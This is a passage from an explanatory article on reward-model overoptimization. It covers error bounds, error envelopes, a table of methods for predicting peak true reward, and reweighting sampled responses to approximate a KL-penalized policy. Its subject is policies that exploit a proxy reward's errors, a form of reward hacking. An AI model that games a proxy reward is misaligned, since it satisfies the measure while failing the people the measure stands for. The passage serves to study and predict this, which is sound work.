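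Above 2 nats, the bound is weaker than the obvious limit that the average error can't change by more than W. The paper also proposes an error envelope, a function that limits the overestimate at each distance from the starting model. An envelope that stays small near the starting model would give much better guarantees, but someone would have to establish it for the reward model in question. The overestimate doesn't depend on distance alone, as another of the paper's examples shows. The proxy overestimates the reward of a policy 0.28 nats away by 0.15, and that of a policy only 0.013 nats away by 0.40, because the closer policy moves towards the proxy's error.

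### What each prediction requires

| Method | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves of Gao and colleagues | Gold scores from earlier runs with similar proxies and the same method | Estimate of the peak |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of the starting model's responses | Estimate of the peak |
| Ceiling of Aouad and colleagues | Number of comparisons, spread of true rewards, share of relevant responses | Upper limit on the gain |
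| Error envelope | Limit on the proxy's error for all reachable policies | Lower limit on the gain |

The number of comparisons is the easiest of these to know, but p isn't directly observable. The ceiling also doesn't show whether a decline occurs below it. The error envelope gives the strongest guarantee but is the hardest to justify, since it must cover responses no one has seen yet. A sample of true scores is the most practical basis for predicting a peak, because it measures the actual relationship between the two rewards.

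Such a sample can also give a rough prediction for reinforcement learning. With a divergence penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ grows as the penalty weakens, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Aouad and colleagues approximated this policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. A designer with true scores for the sampled responses could average them under the same weights to estimate where true reward peaks as λ grows. But a pool of 8,192 responses can represent a divergence of at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and it leaves out any new responses that training might produce.
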